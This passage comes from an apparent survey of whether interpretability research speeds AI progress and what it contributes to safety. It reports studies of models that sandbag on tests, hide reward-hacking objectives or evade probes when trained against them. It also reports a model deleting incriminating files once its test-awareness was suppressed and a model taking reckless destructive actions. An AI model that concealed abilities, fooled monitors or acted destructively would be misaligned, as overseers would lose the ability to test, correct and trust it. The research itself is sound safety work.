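The finding could still help developers indirectly. If reinforcement learning mostly teaches timing, there may be more efficient ways to teach it, and Venhoff and colleagues hope their work will inform "more efficient methods for eliciting reasoning from base models". MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, supported the research, so any resulting gain would be a capability externality in the strict sense. But ordinary training is already an efficient option. Venhoff and colleagues cite a separate study in which a very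 small trained addition to the weights recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance.

### Abilities that a model conceals in tests

Researchers also use a model's internals to find abilities that it hides. A model sandbags if it deliberately does badly on a test. Developers rely on tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they could release a sandbagging model with too few safeguards.

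The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether people could detect models that underperform on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent 160 hours looking for those two, using transcripts, prompts and probes. It identified one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three remaining models. Probes gave better evidence than transcripts, but harmless habits that the first team had trained into the models, such as overusing double negatives, caused false alarms.

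The second team got better results with ordinary training. Training each sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. But this sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so even with this method the team classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues advise developers to use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. They caution that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for their own reasons.

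A later study, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), found an edit to activations that works as well as training, at least on artificial cases. The researchers trained eleven open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions badly without a password. For a model that scores 90% with the password and 10% without it, recovering 95% of the gap means scoring 86%.

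| Models that underperform | Gap recovered by the edit |
|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models, multiple choice | 94% to 101% |
| Three models trained by reinforcement learning to underperform when tested | 95% to 101% |
| Three password-locked programming models, writing code | 92% to 105% |
| One password-locked general model, writing code | 39% |
| Password-locked models with an added defence that disrupts their activations | −11% |

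Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% on the first group, so the edit matched it without changing any weights. But the edit requires examples of the same model answering honestly, and someone who suspects a real model of sandbagging may not have any. When Le and colleagues built the edit from models prompted to underperform, it also recovered almost nothing from models trained to underperform. They have not tested it on a model that began to sandbag without anyone training or prompting it to.

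Researchers can sometimes raise a model's scores without understanding its internals. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that adding random noise to models prompted to underperform raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and test. Adding noise also worked on two password-locked models. But when Le and colleagues tried it on their own eleven models, they recovered no more than 3%.

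Whether these techniques make a model more dangerous depends on who uses them. A tester who gets a higher score has corrected an earlier underestimate, and the developer can add safeguards before release. But someone who has obtained a model with a suppressed ability can use the same techniques to make it more useful to them. Le and colleagues acknowledge this use, but point out that it requires access to the model's activations, and that people with such access can already fine-tune the model to similar effect.

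### How steering compares with a prompt

Outside such experiments, steering is often unreliable. Tan and colleagues tested vectors for 40 sets of questions about traits and opinions. In several sets, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though they had balanced the labels when building the vectors. The vectors often still worked when the surrounding prompt changed, but were weaker on average.

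*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the differences from individual pairs of examples point in nearly the same direction as their average. In the honesty example, the differences (2, 1) and (4, 1) both have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the average, where 1 means exactly the same direction. If the differences were (2, 1) and (−2, 1), the average would be (0, 1) and the similarity only 0.45, a sign that the pairs have little in common. Researchers could use this check to discard poor vectors before relying on them.

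Even a reliable vector needs to be compared with simply prompting the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade reduces it sharply. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. The table averages the results over the two layers tested in each model.

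| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that alters activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small additions to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean-difference steering vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Only prompting improved much with the larger model, which suggests that steering may fall further behind as models get better at following instructions. Stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction for every steering method. The mean-difference vectors were much better at detecting concepts than at producing them, and they slightly outperformed prompting at detection.

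Better feature selection can narrow this gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. When they chose and labelled features with their own supervised method, they came close to LoRA's performance on the benchmark. But LoRA performed worse than prompting in the original results.

AxBench covers only two fairly small models and tests control over the content of answers, so it doesn't show whether steering can help a model solve harder problems. Prompting was also unreliable against sandbagging, where the main alternative to steering is fine-tuning. Still, for most of the uses researchers have tested, another method works at least as well as steering and requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

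### Open weights

Steering and editing require access to a model's activations or weights. Unless the weights are stolen, only the developer and those it trusts can normally use these tools on a closed model. The developer may also use the model's internals to guide training, which is a more direct way to build a stronger system than steering or editing.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can steer the model, edit it and share the result. They can also remove any filter on its input and output, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. Most of the added danger comes from the release itself. According to Barez and colleagues, safety training often suppresses dangerous abilities without removing them, and later fine-tuning can bring them back, even if it is done for an unrelated purpose. Interpretability tools may make such changes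 easier or more precise, because they can need only a few examples and no training run. The evidence so far does not show that they raise an open model's abilities more than fine-tuning does.

Knowledge of how a model's internal safeguards work can help people defeat them. Barez and colleagues compare this with red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults, which also informs both attackers and defenders. They recommend that developers combine several independent safeguards and test them against attackers who know exactly how they work. They also recommend that researchers give developers the chance to fix a weakness before publishing the details. They do not think the risk justifies restricting interpretability research.

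None of these tools can bring out an ability that a model never acquired. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The missing ability remained hard to restore even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. This filtering is expensive because it has to happen before the main training run, and a model connected to the internet may still look up what it never learned.

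## Model internals in frontier training and automated AI research

Steering and editing change a model after training. A developer who can look inside a model during training can also use the findings to influence what it learns next. This would most directly confirm Kross's third claim, that interpretability work on the newest models speeds up AI progress. In a more speculative version of the claim, AI systems do interpretability research and use the results to design their successors.

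### Choosing what a model learns from an example

Goodfire, an interpretability company, calls its approach to training intentional design. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out the idea in February 2026 in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He argues that developers now work by guess and check, training a model, testing it, adjusting the data or the objective, and training again. He wants them to see what the model would learn from each training example and to choose which of those lessons it keeps.

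His illustration is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic, but it also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire looks at the gradient, the list of numbers that tells the training software how to change the model. Each sparse-autoencoder feature i gets a score:

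s_i = average over all tokens of z_i (d_i · g)

Here g is the gradient in the residual stream at a given token, d_i is the feature's direction and z_i is its strength at that token. Suppose g is (0.2, 0.6). An arithmetic feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 3 scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and a pirate feature with direction (0, 1) and strength 2 scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. By this measure, the token affects pirate speech twice as much as arithmetic. A real text affects many more features. McGrath's example also strengthened encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So".

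McGrath says that deleting the pirate part of the gradient, which would leave (0.2, 0), doesn't work. The training texts still reward pirate speech, so the model finds another way to represent it. He concludes that developers should not fight backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the gradient. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, which accompanies an interview with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam, describes the alternative as arranging training so that the model naturally learns what the developer wants. McGrath says suitable algorithms exist and names several sources of inspiration, including gradient routing, which controls where in a network the model stores what it learns from particular data.

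McGrath expects intentional design to improve both alignment and training efficiency. For alignment, a language model with a written set of principles could check each training step and discard lessons that conflict with them. For efficiency, training could turn a comment such as "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", which contains far more information than a numerical score, into changes to specific parts of the model. He expects "a dramatically better return to scale", meaning that developers would get more out of the same computing power. Kross's rules of thumb conflict here, because they classify a steering mechanism as less dangerous and a method that makes powerful models cheaper to train as dangerous, and intentional design is supposed to be both.

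Most of this is still a plan. McGrath concedes that a developer could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as by generating arithmetic solutions in ordinary English. Goodfire's current techniques shape only fairly simple behaviours, and a feature's meaning may change as training continues, which would make its label wrong. The essay is good evidence that a company wants to use interpretability to train models more efficiently, but it reports no efficiency gain for a frontier model.

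### Rewarding a model for what a probe reads

Goodfire's first demonstration concerned hallucinations, the false claims that language models make with apparent confidence. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check an answer easily, as it can in mathematics and programming. Checking a long answer about history takes more work because someone has to look up every claim. Probes might provide feedback with less work if the model's activations already contain information about which claims are false.

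Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tested this on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They used a collection of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to label each one as supported or not. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations:

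- The localisation probe finds the words that make a checkable claim.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
- The retraction probe judges whether a retraction properly withdraws a false claim.
- The correction probe judges whether a correction replaces it with a true one.

The localisation and classification probes monitor the model as it writes. If the estimated probability that a claim is false passes a threshold, the software prompts the model, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct the claim. The software can then insert the retraction or correction into the answer before the model continues.

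The other two probes are used to compute the reward during training. The researchers multiplied scores for legibility, relevance and the quality of the retraction or correction. The original Gemma judged legibility and relevance in words, and a probe scored the quality of the retraction or correction. A correction with full marks for legibility and relevance and a probe score of 0.8 would receive a reward of 0.8, while an illegible one would receive almost nothing. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the text written by the model in training, rather than the activations of the model in training itself.

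After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. To get this result, the system sampled 32 responses to each suspect claim and used the probes to choose among them.

| Source of the reduction | Share of the original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims on its own | 10% |
| Corrections and retractions in the text prevent later errors | 35% |
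| Corrections and retractions resolve individual false claims | 13% |

Only the 10% remains if an operator runs the trained model without probes. Much of the 35% does not depend on the training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, reports that inserting corrections prevented 24.9% of hallucinations even in Gemma without this training. Most of the benefit therefore came from monitoring the model as it ran rather than from changing it.

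When the software inserted corrections into the text, 85% of the claims that the monitor flagged were false, but it flagged only 56% of all false claims. The trained model corrected 22% of the false claims that the monitor flagged, retracted another 36%, and left the remaining 42% unresolved.

The trained model was no more capable than the original on standard tests. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its other scores moved by a point or less. It made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. It retracted claims more often than it corrected them, which is relevant to Hendrycks and Mazeika's distinction between accuracy and honesty. Correcting a claim requires the model to produce the right answer, which is closer to a general capability, whereas retracting one only requires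 it to admit doubt.

The cost saving matters more for AI progress. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to calculate the rewards for the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800. The probes were also better than Gemma's own written grades at choosing among 256 responses, with choices that were right nearly 15 percentage points more often.

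This kind of feedback could help developers improve abilities that have no automatic check. The researchers want to apply it to flattery and to making code and written reasoning shorter without loss of performance, which would improve efficiency. But they have tested it on only one behaviour in one medium-sized model. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so its mistakes could affect both, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

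### When the probe is also the safety test

Many safety researchers think developers should not train on model internals at all, and some call it "the most forbidden technique". They worry that such training can hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. Suppose a model represents a false statement with the activations (2, 0), and a probe detects it by reading the first number. Training that penalises the probe's reading might teach the model to make fewer false statements. But it might instead move the information to the second number, giving (0, 2), and teach the later layers to use it from there. The probe would then read 0 even though the model still made false statements and represented them as false.

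If that happened, the developer would lose an independent check on the model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compares the check he hopes for to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a model for faults such as a tendency to deceive, try to fix them with further training, then scan again to check the result. If the same scan also supplied the training signal, a clean result would be much weaker evidence that the faults were gone. Even under Amodei's plan, a developer who keeps retraining until the scan comes back clean may end up with a model whose faults the scan cannot detect.

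Critics add that training on activations would leave developers nowhere else to look for signs of bad intentions. If they train a model to behave well in tests, they can still check its written reasoning. If they train on the reasoning as well, they can check the activations. Once they train on those too, good behaviour, harmless reasoning and clean activations could all be products of the training.

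Goodfire's frozen copy blocks the simplest form of evasion, because the reward depends only on the text and the trained model can't raise it just by rearranging its own activations. The model can still learn to write text that the frozen copy scores too highly. In *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model of 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe ranked a random correct solution above a random incorrect one about 98% of the time. When they made this probe part of the reward, the model's performance collapsed. A probe can be accurate on the answers a model normally gives and still be a bad guide once training searches for answers that it scores highly.

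In the hallucination experiment, Prasad and colleagues found that the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run, and they say that further optimisation might change the result. The experiment also concerns hallucinations, which outsiders can check by searching the web, whereas a model that concealed a plan would be much harder to grade.

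In the Goodfire essay, McGrath proposes dividing the tools into a training set and a test set. The training tools must use little compute because they run at every step, while testing before release can be slower and more thorough. He suggests sparse autoencoders for training and, for testing, either AI agents that investigate a model or language models that answer questions about its activations. He acknowledges that the solution is hypothetical and that tools may share assumptions, such as the superposition hypothesis. If training makes one tool fail by breaking a shared assumption, the others may fail too.

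Other researchers defend the work on broader grounds. One who has studied such methods argues that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what people want, and that nobody yet knows whether internals are a worse measure than behaviour. Training usually finds whatever is easiest to learn, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. They are more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so. Each new probe would find the information wherever the model had moved it, and training would then move it again, perhaps until no probe could read it. They also doubt that interpretability is reliable enough to be worth keeping out of training for use as a test, since they know of no lie detector for models that they would trust.

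A critic replied that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. If a method seems to stop a model from cheating and helps the product, developers will probably use it unless someone shows that it hides the cheating. They may have no independent detector to check for this. The defender agreed that it is a priority to find out how easily training breaks these tools. That justifies studying the question on small models, but not using the method on a frontier model before the answer is known.

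Losing a safety tool and speeding up capabilities are different harms, and either can occur without the other. Using a probe to make a model's code tidier could improve the product without affecting anyone's ability to detect deception, and the defender expects such uses to damage audits less than attempts to train away deception. A developer who trains against a deception probe, by contrast, may ruin the probe without making the model more capable. Kross's third claim is about speed, so most of the dispute about forbidden techniques has little to do with whether that claim is true.

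### Commercial motives and what developers report

Amodei gives developers a commercial reason to invest in interpretability. He writes that Anthropic will try to use it to "create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations. For instance, the law requires lenders to be able to explain some mortgage decisions, so they can't use a model that nobody can interpret for those decisions. He tells competitors who don't want Anthropic to have this advantage to invest more in interpretability themselves.

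His main argument was that AI systems as able as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, while a reliable scan might take five to ten years. Anthropic wanted interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. To gain time, he favoured limits on chip exports to China, because he thought democracies could then use part of a one- or two-year lead to work on interpretability. He hoped competition would help interpretability catch up with capabilities, but sales won through better explanations would also help pay for a company's next model.

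The advantage Amodei describes comes from explaining models to customers, which does not require using internals in training. The clearest developer statement about training comes from Alibaba. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the company's Qwen team, presents sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models as tools for model development. One application deals with models that unexpectedly switch language, for example by putting Chinese words in an English answer. The team found that a feature for the Chinese language grew stronger over the tokens before such a switch. During fine-tuning on other languages, it added a penalty for each such feature:

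penalty = max(0, f − α)

Here f is the feature's current strength and α is its average strength in the language of the text. If α is 1, a strength of 4 gives a penalty of 3, and a strength of 0.5 gives none.

In the larger of two fine-tuning experiments, the penalty reduced unexpected switches to Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22% of answers in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.96% to 0.66% in an 8-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model's benchmark scores changed by between −2.9 and +2.4 points, with no clear improvement overall. Unlike Goodfire's reward, this penalty acts directly on the activations of the model being trained, so it could in principle have taught the model to hide the feature. But the switches themselves became rarer, which anyone can verify by reading the answers.

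The Qwen team also used features to choose training data. It looked for safety-related features that existing examples seldom activated, generated new examples meant to activate each one, and kept those that did. The team then measured how often the fine-tuned model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones.

| Safety examples used in fine-tuning | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| 8,000 ordinary examples | 71.75% |
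| 4,000 ordinary and 4,000 generated without features | 72.00% |
| 4,000 ordinary and 4,000 generated from features | 77.75% |
| 120,000 ordinary examples | 78.75% |

Alibaba Cloud claims in its announcement that this method makes training data about 15 times as efficient, which matches the ratio of 120,000 examples to 8,000. The gain is in safety training, but a developer could try the same method for any ability that has identifiable features. The company also says interpretability can serve as "one of the core engines driving model evolution". But the experiments used fairly small models and do not establish that Alibaba trained a released Qwen model this way.

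Developers can also monitor internals during training without using them as a reward. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model it gave only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the document that accompanied the model, an automated system sampled the model's output during its later training. It flagged samples in which features for deception or cheating were unusually strong, then grouped them and filtered them for concerning behaviour. The purpose was to find problems, and the summary mentions no gain in capability.

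Researchers disagree about how easily a frontier developer could go further. The defender of research on internals thinks changing a highly optimised training system would be so much trouble that companies would do it only for a large gain. Another researcher estimated that adding a probe would take a few days at most. Developers have long used reward models, which typically calculate a score from the activations in their last layer, much as a probe would. The engineering is therefore unlikely to delay developers for long if the method gives them better models. Some critics expect Goodfire to make its money by selling such methods to developers, while others point out that it already has clients for its scientific work.

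### AI systems that study other AI systems

Some safety researchers fear that interpretability could speed up progress far more if AI systems did it themselves. Developers usually improve a design by training many variants and keeping the best, which takes time and many chips. An AI system that could reverse-engineer networks might work out which algorithm a network has learned, find where it wastes computation and write a better version. If the new system were also better at reverse engineering, it could repeat the process on itself.

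A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the first redesign takes 12 months and each one makes the next twice as fast. The total time for any number of redesigns then stays below

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

But if every redesign also needs a three-month training run that nobody can shorten, there can be at most four redesigns a year. The extreme version of the argument therefore requires understanding to replace most training runs. So far it has rarely done so. Three teams in turn proposed different explanations of small networks that combine rearrangements. Alibaba's researchers chose their attention gate by training about 30 variants, and explained why it worked only afterward.

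McGrath addresses this fear in the Goodfire essay, writing that he does not want to create a superintelligence through recursive self-improvement and that Goodfire is not trying to. The company plans to build agents that extract scientific knowledge from specialised models, such as those that predict protein shapes. But it also wants to use such agents to test language models, so the tools would not be limited to biology.

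Interpretability is already automated to a modest extent. Barez and colleagues describe a standard procedure in which a language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes an explanation, such as "Python code that reads and writes files". Another model then uses the explanation to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. If the predictions for four texts are 0, 1, 9 and 1 and the real strengths are 0, 0, 8 and 2, the correlation is about 0.98, and the explanation passes. This shows that the explanation predicts when the feature is active, but not what the model uses the feature for, which someone would need to know to redesign the model.

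Some newer systems search for circuits and describe what they compute, and others audit models or change their features. Another recent technique trains one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description, so a poor description leads to a poor reconstruction. These systems help because a model contains far more to explain than people could handle themselves. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

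Automation also makes errors harder to catch. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%. For 30 million features, that means 1.5 million explanations, or 25,000 hours of work at one minute each. One language model can also repeat the same mistake for every feature it explains, whereas a human team's mistakes vary. The survey also warns of a feedback loop. If developers use automated explanations to improve a model and then use that model to write more explanations, early errors may grow while the scores keep rising. A system that used such explanations to redesign itself could easily make itself worse.

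### What the figures on automated research measure

AI already does much of the programming at one leading laboratory. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code had become the bottleneck. Anthropic explained this with Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

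1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If interpretability took up 10% of a laboratory's research time and AI did all of it instantly, research as a whole would be only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast. This estimate counts only the time saved. Interpretability could have a larger effect if its findings led to better models, but removing one bottleneck would still expose others, such as computing power or human review.

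Anthropic considers full recursive self-improvement possible but not inevitable. The Decoder describes three scenarios from the company's announcement. In the first, progress levels off, which Anthropic thinks unlikely. In the second, where Anthropic places itself, AI keeps making research more efficient while people decide its direction, so a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without people in charge.

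The 80% figure covers all the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. It does not separate out code written for interpretability, or measure whether an interpretability finding made any of the work faster. To measure that speedup, a laboratory would have to give some of its research agents tools for reading model internals, withhold them from others, and compare the results. The 2026 study of AI agents investigating other models made this kind of comparison for auditing, and the tools gave no clear advantage.

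## What interpretability of large models has contributed to safety

Interpretability research may be worth some risk of speeding up AI progress if it also makes AI safer. One way to measure the safety benefit is to hide a fault in a model and test whether people who can examine the model's internals find the fault more often than people who can't.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a search of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the work that the score should measure. They had trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

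That doesn't establish that the teams needed interpretability. The experiment also introduced a method that uses only the model's text. The auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, which may reveal something the model has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant. A team also can't repeat the search once it knows the answer, so it is hard to separate the value of a tool from the team's skill.

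Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, because an agent can start afresh any number of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The team then trained every model not to confess, and for half of them this training also penalised examples of confession. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

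The agent could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with one extra tool, averaged over all the models.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper that has the model continue many different texts | 58.0% |
| Helper that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Helper that supplies the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

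The three helpers are language models that write varied prompts without access to model internals. Tools that read or change activations did worse. They were most useful on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, where five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered the rate by three to four points. Steering towards honesty hurt because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

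The results for one model were more encouraging. It was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse-autoencoder features. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. However, it succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two helpers. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the tools for reading internals helped the agent discover this, but the helper that wrote user messages exposed it in nearly every attempt.

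These results depend on the agent as well as the tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Its sparse-autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have made better use of the same evidence. No tool, including the text-only ones, raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points on models that had learned from conversations and received the stricter training.

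A newer tool, the technique that turns activations into words and back, has done better on the model from the original experiment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that agents with this tool found the root cause of the model's misalignment more often than agents without it. Agents with the tool could succeed even without the training data that had caused the misalignment. This is good evidence that reading internals can help, but it comes from a single target model, and AuditBench did not include the tool.

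AuditBench did include a similar tool, the activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that current oracles hallucinate and give vague answers. The researchers improved the training in four ways, which made the oracles much more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

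An auditor also needs to know when to believe such an answer. A well-calibrated oracle is right about 90% of the time when it answers with 90% confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (Galke Poech, 2026) reports that current oracles lack reliable confidence estimates. For free-text answers, the best of five methods was to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the answers agreed.

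### Looking inside a model before its release

In 2025 Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, and believed that nobody had done this with a frontier model before. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published with the model, reports that Claude models rarely misbehave after remarking that a situation looks like a test. Anthropic worried that the models might also recognise tests without saying so, in which case good results on its safety tests could overstate how well they behave in ordinary use.

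The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer, then compared an early version of the model with the finished one. Features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those that had grown most in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, but they had hardly changed on ordinary documents. The researchers then ran the model on 100 of the scenarios while suppressing 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested.

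| Model | Scenarios with a misaligned action |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, random features altered | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, most effective test-awareness directions suppressed | 8% to 9% |
| Sonnet 4, the previous model, unaltered | about 11% |

The random features serve as a comparison because any strong enough disturbance might make a model behave badly. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete files that incriminated it and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the directions, it deleted the files. This suggests that the model had refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so, although the suppression may also have weakened its reasoning.

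The effect varied between tests. In scenarios about financial crime, the model never misbehaved, whichever direction the researchers suppressed. Anthropic also measured four of the features in an earlier version of the model without altering anything, and found they predicted misbehaviour only weakly. It concluded that awareness of being tested explained part but not all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models.

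The audit therefore gave Anthropic a reason to trust its behavioural tests somewhat less and to make them more realistic. Anthropic recommends such audits as a standard part of safety testing for frontier models, but in its account of this one it mentions no release decision that depended on the findings. An audit that delayed a release or led the developer to add a safeguard would be stronger evidence that studying internals makes deployed systems safer.

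By February 2026, when it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was experimenting with activation oracles, sparse-autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another, as practical tools for investigating the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the audit traced this to a fault in the training data. Written descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it strongly represented the user as a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this lead and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

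The researchers confirmed the fault by reading the data. This check matters because the tool's descriptions can be wrong. For example, it might describe a text about a historical dynasty as naming a particular king when it doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the descriptions usually get the theme right, and that a claim in them is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They can't check directly whether a model believes it is in a test, so they check whether the signs of this belief vary as expected. The tool finds more of these signs in test transcripts than in real conversations, and fewer when researchers make a test more realistic.

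Anthropic also suppressed Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. The company found that this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. One explanation is that the tests make the model look safer than it is. Another is that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would also protect against misuse in ordinary use. Thezvi writes that it should not be very hard to test which is right.

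In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model reasoned silently about how its answers would be scored in training. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the next model, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. If that reading is correct, teaching the model which actions are forbidden is unlikely to be enough, because it already knows. A developer could not easily have discovered that awareness from the actions alone.

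### Probes in deployed products

The clearest use of internals in a working product is more modest. Google has put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect people who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. Having a second language model check every request can double the cost of running the system. A probe adds very little to that cost because it reads activations that the main model computes anyway.

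Probes that worked on short prompts often failed on long ones. Suppose a probe gives each token a score and treats a prompt as harmful if its average score is above zero. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is

(10 × 5 − 990 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.94

and the probe lets the prompt through. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens instead. In this simplified example that is 5, however much harmless text surrounds the attack. The real probe also learns to give some tokens more weight than others.

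The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The combined system allows requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain cases to the language model. It made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error rates are uncertain.

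None of this reliably stops an attacker who keeps changing the prompt in response to failures. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. The probes detect what a user wants. This is easier than detecting what a model is concealing, because people can label harmful requests and use them as training examples.

Probes can add protection even alongside other monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that, in tests of a simple probe on Claude Sonnet 4, errors were more independent between the probe and a separate monitoring model than between two monitoring models. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, 10% get past both when they miss the same attacks, but only 1% do when their errors are fully independent.

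This work is useful for safety and has little obvious benefit to capabilities. It also requires hardly any understanding of the model. Engineers need to know that activations contain information about a user's intent, but not how the model computes or uses that information.

### The record of sparse autoencoders

Researchers put much more effort into sparse autoencoders, partly in the hope of finding the concepts a model really uses. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders gave them an advantage in a practical task, recognising harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on new kinds of prompt. Some hid a harmful request behind an unfamiliar jailbreak, and others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capitals.

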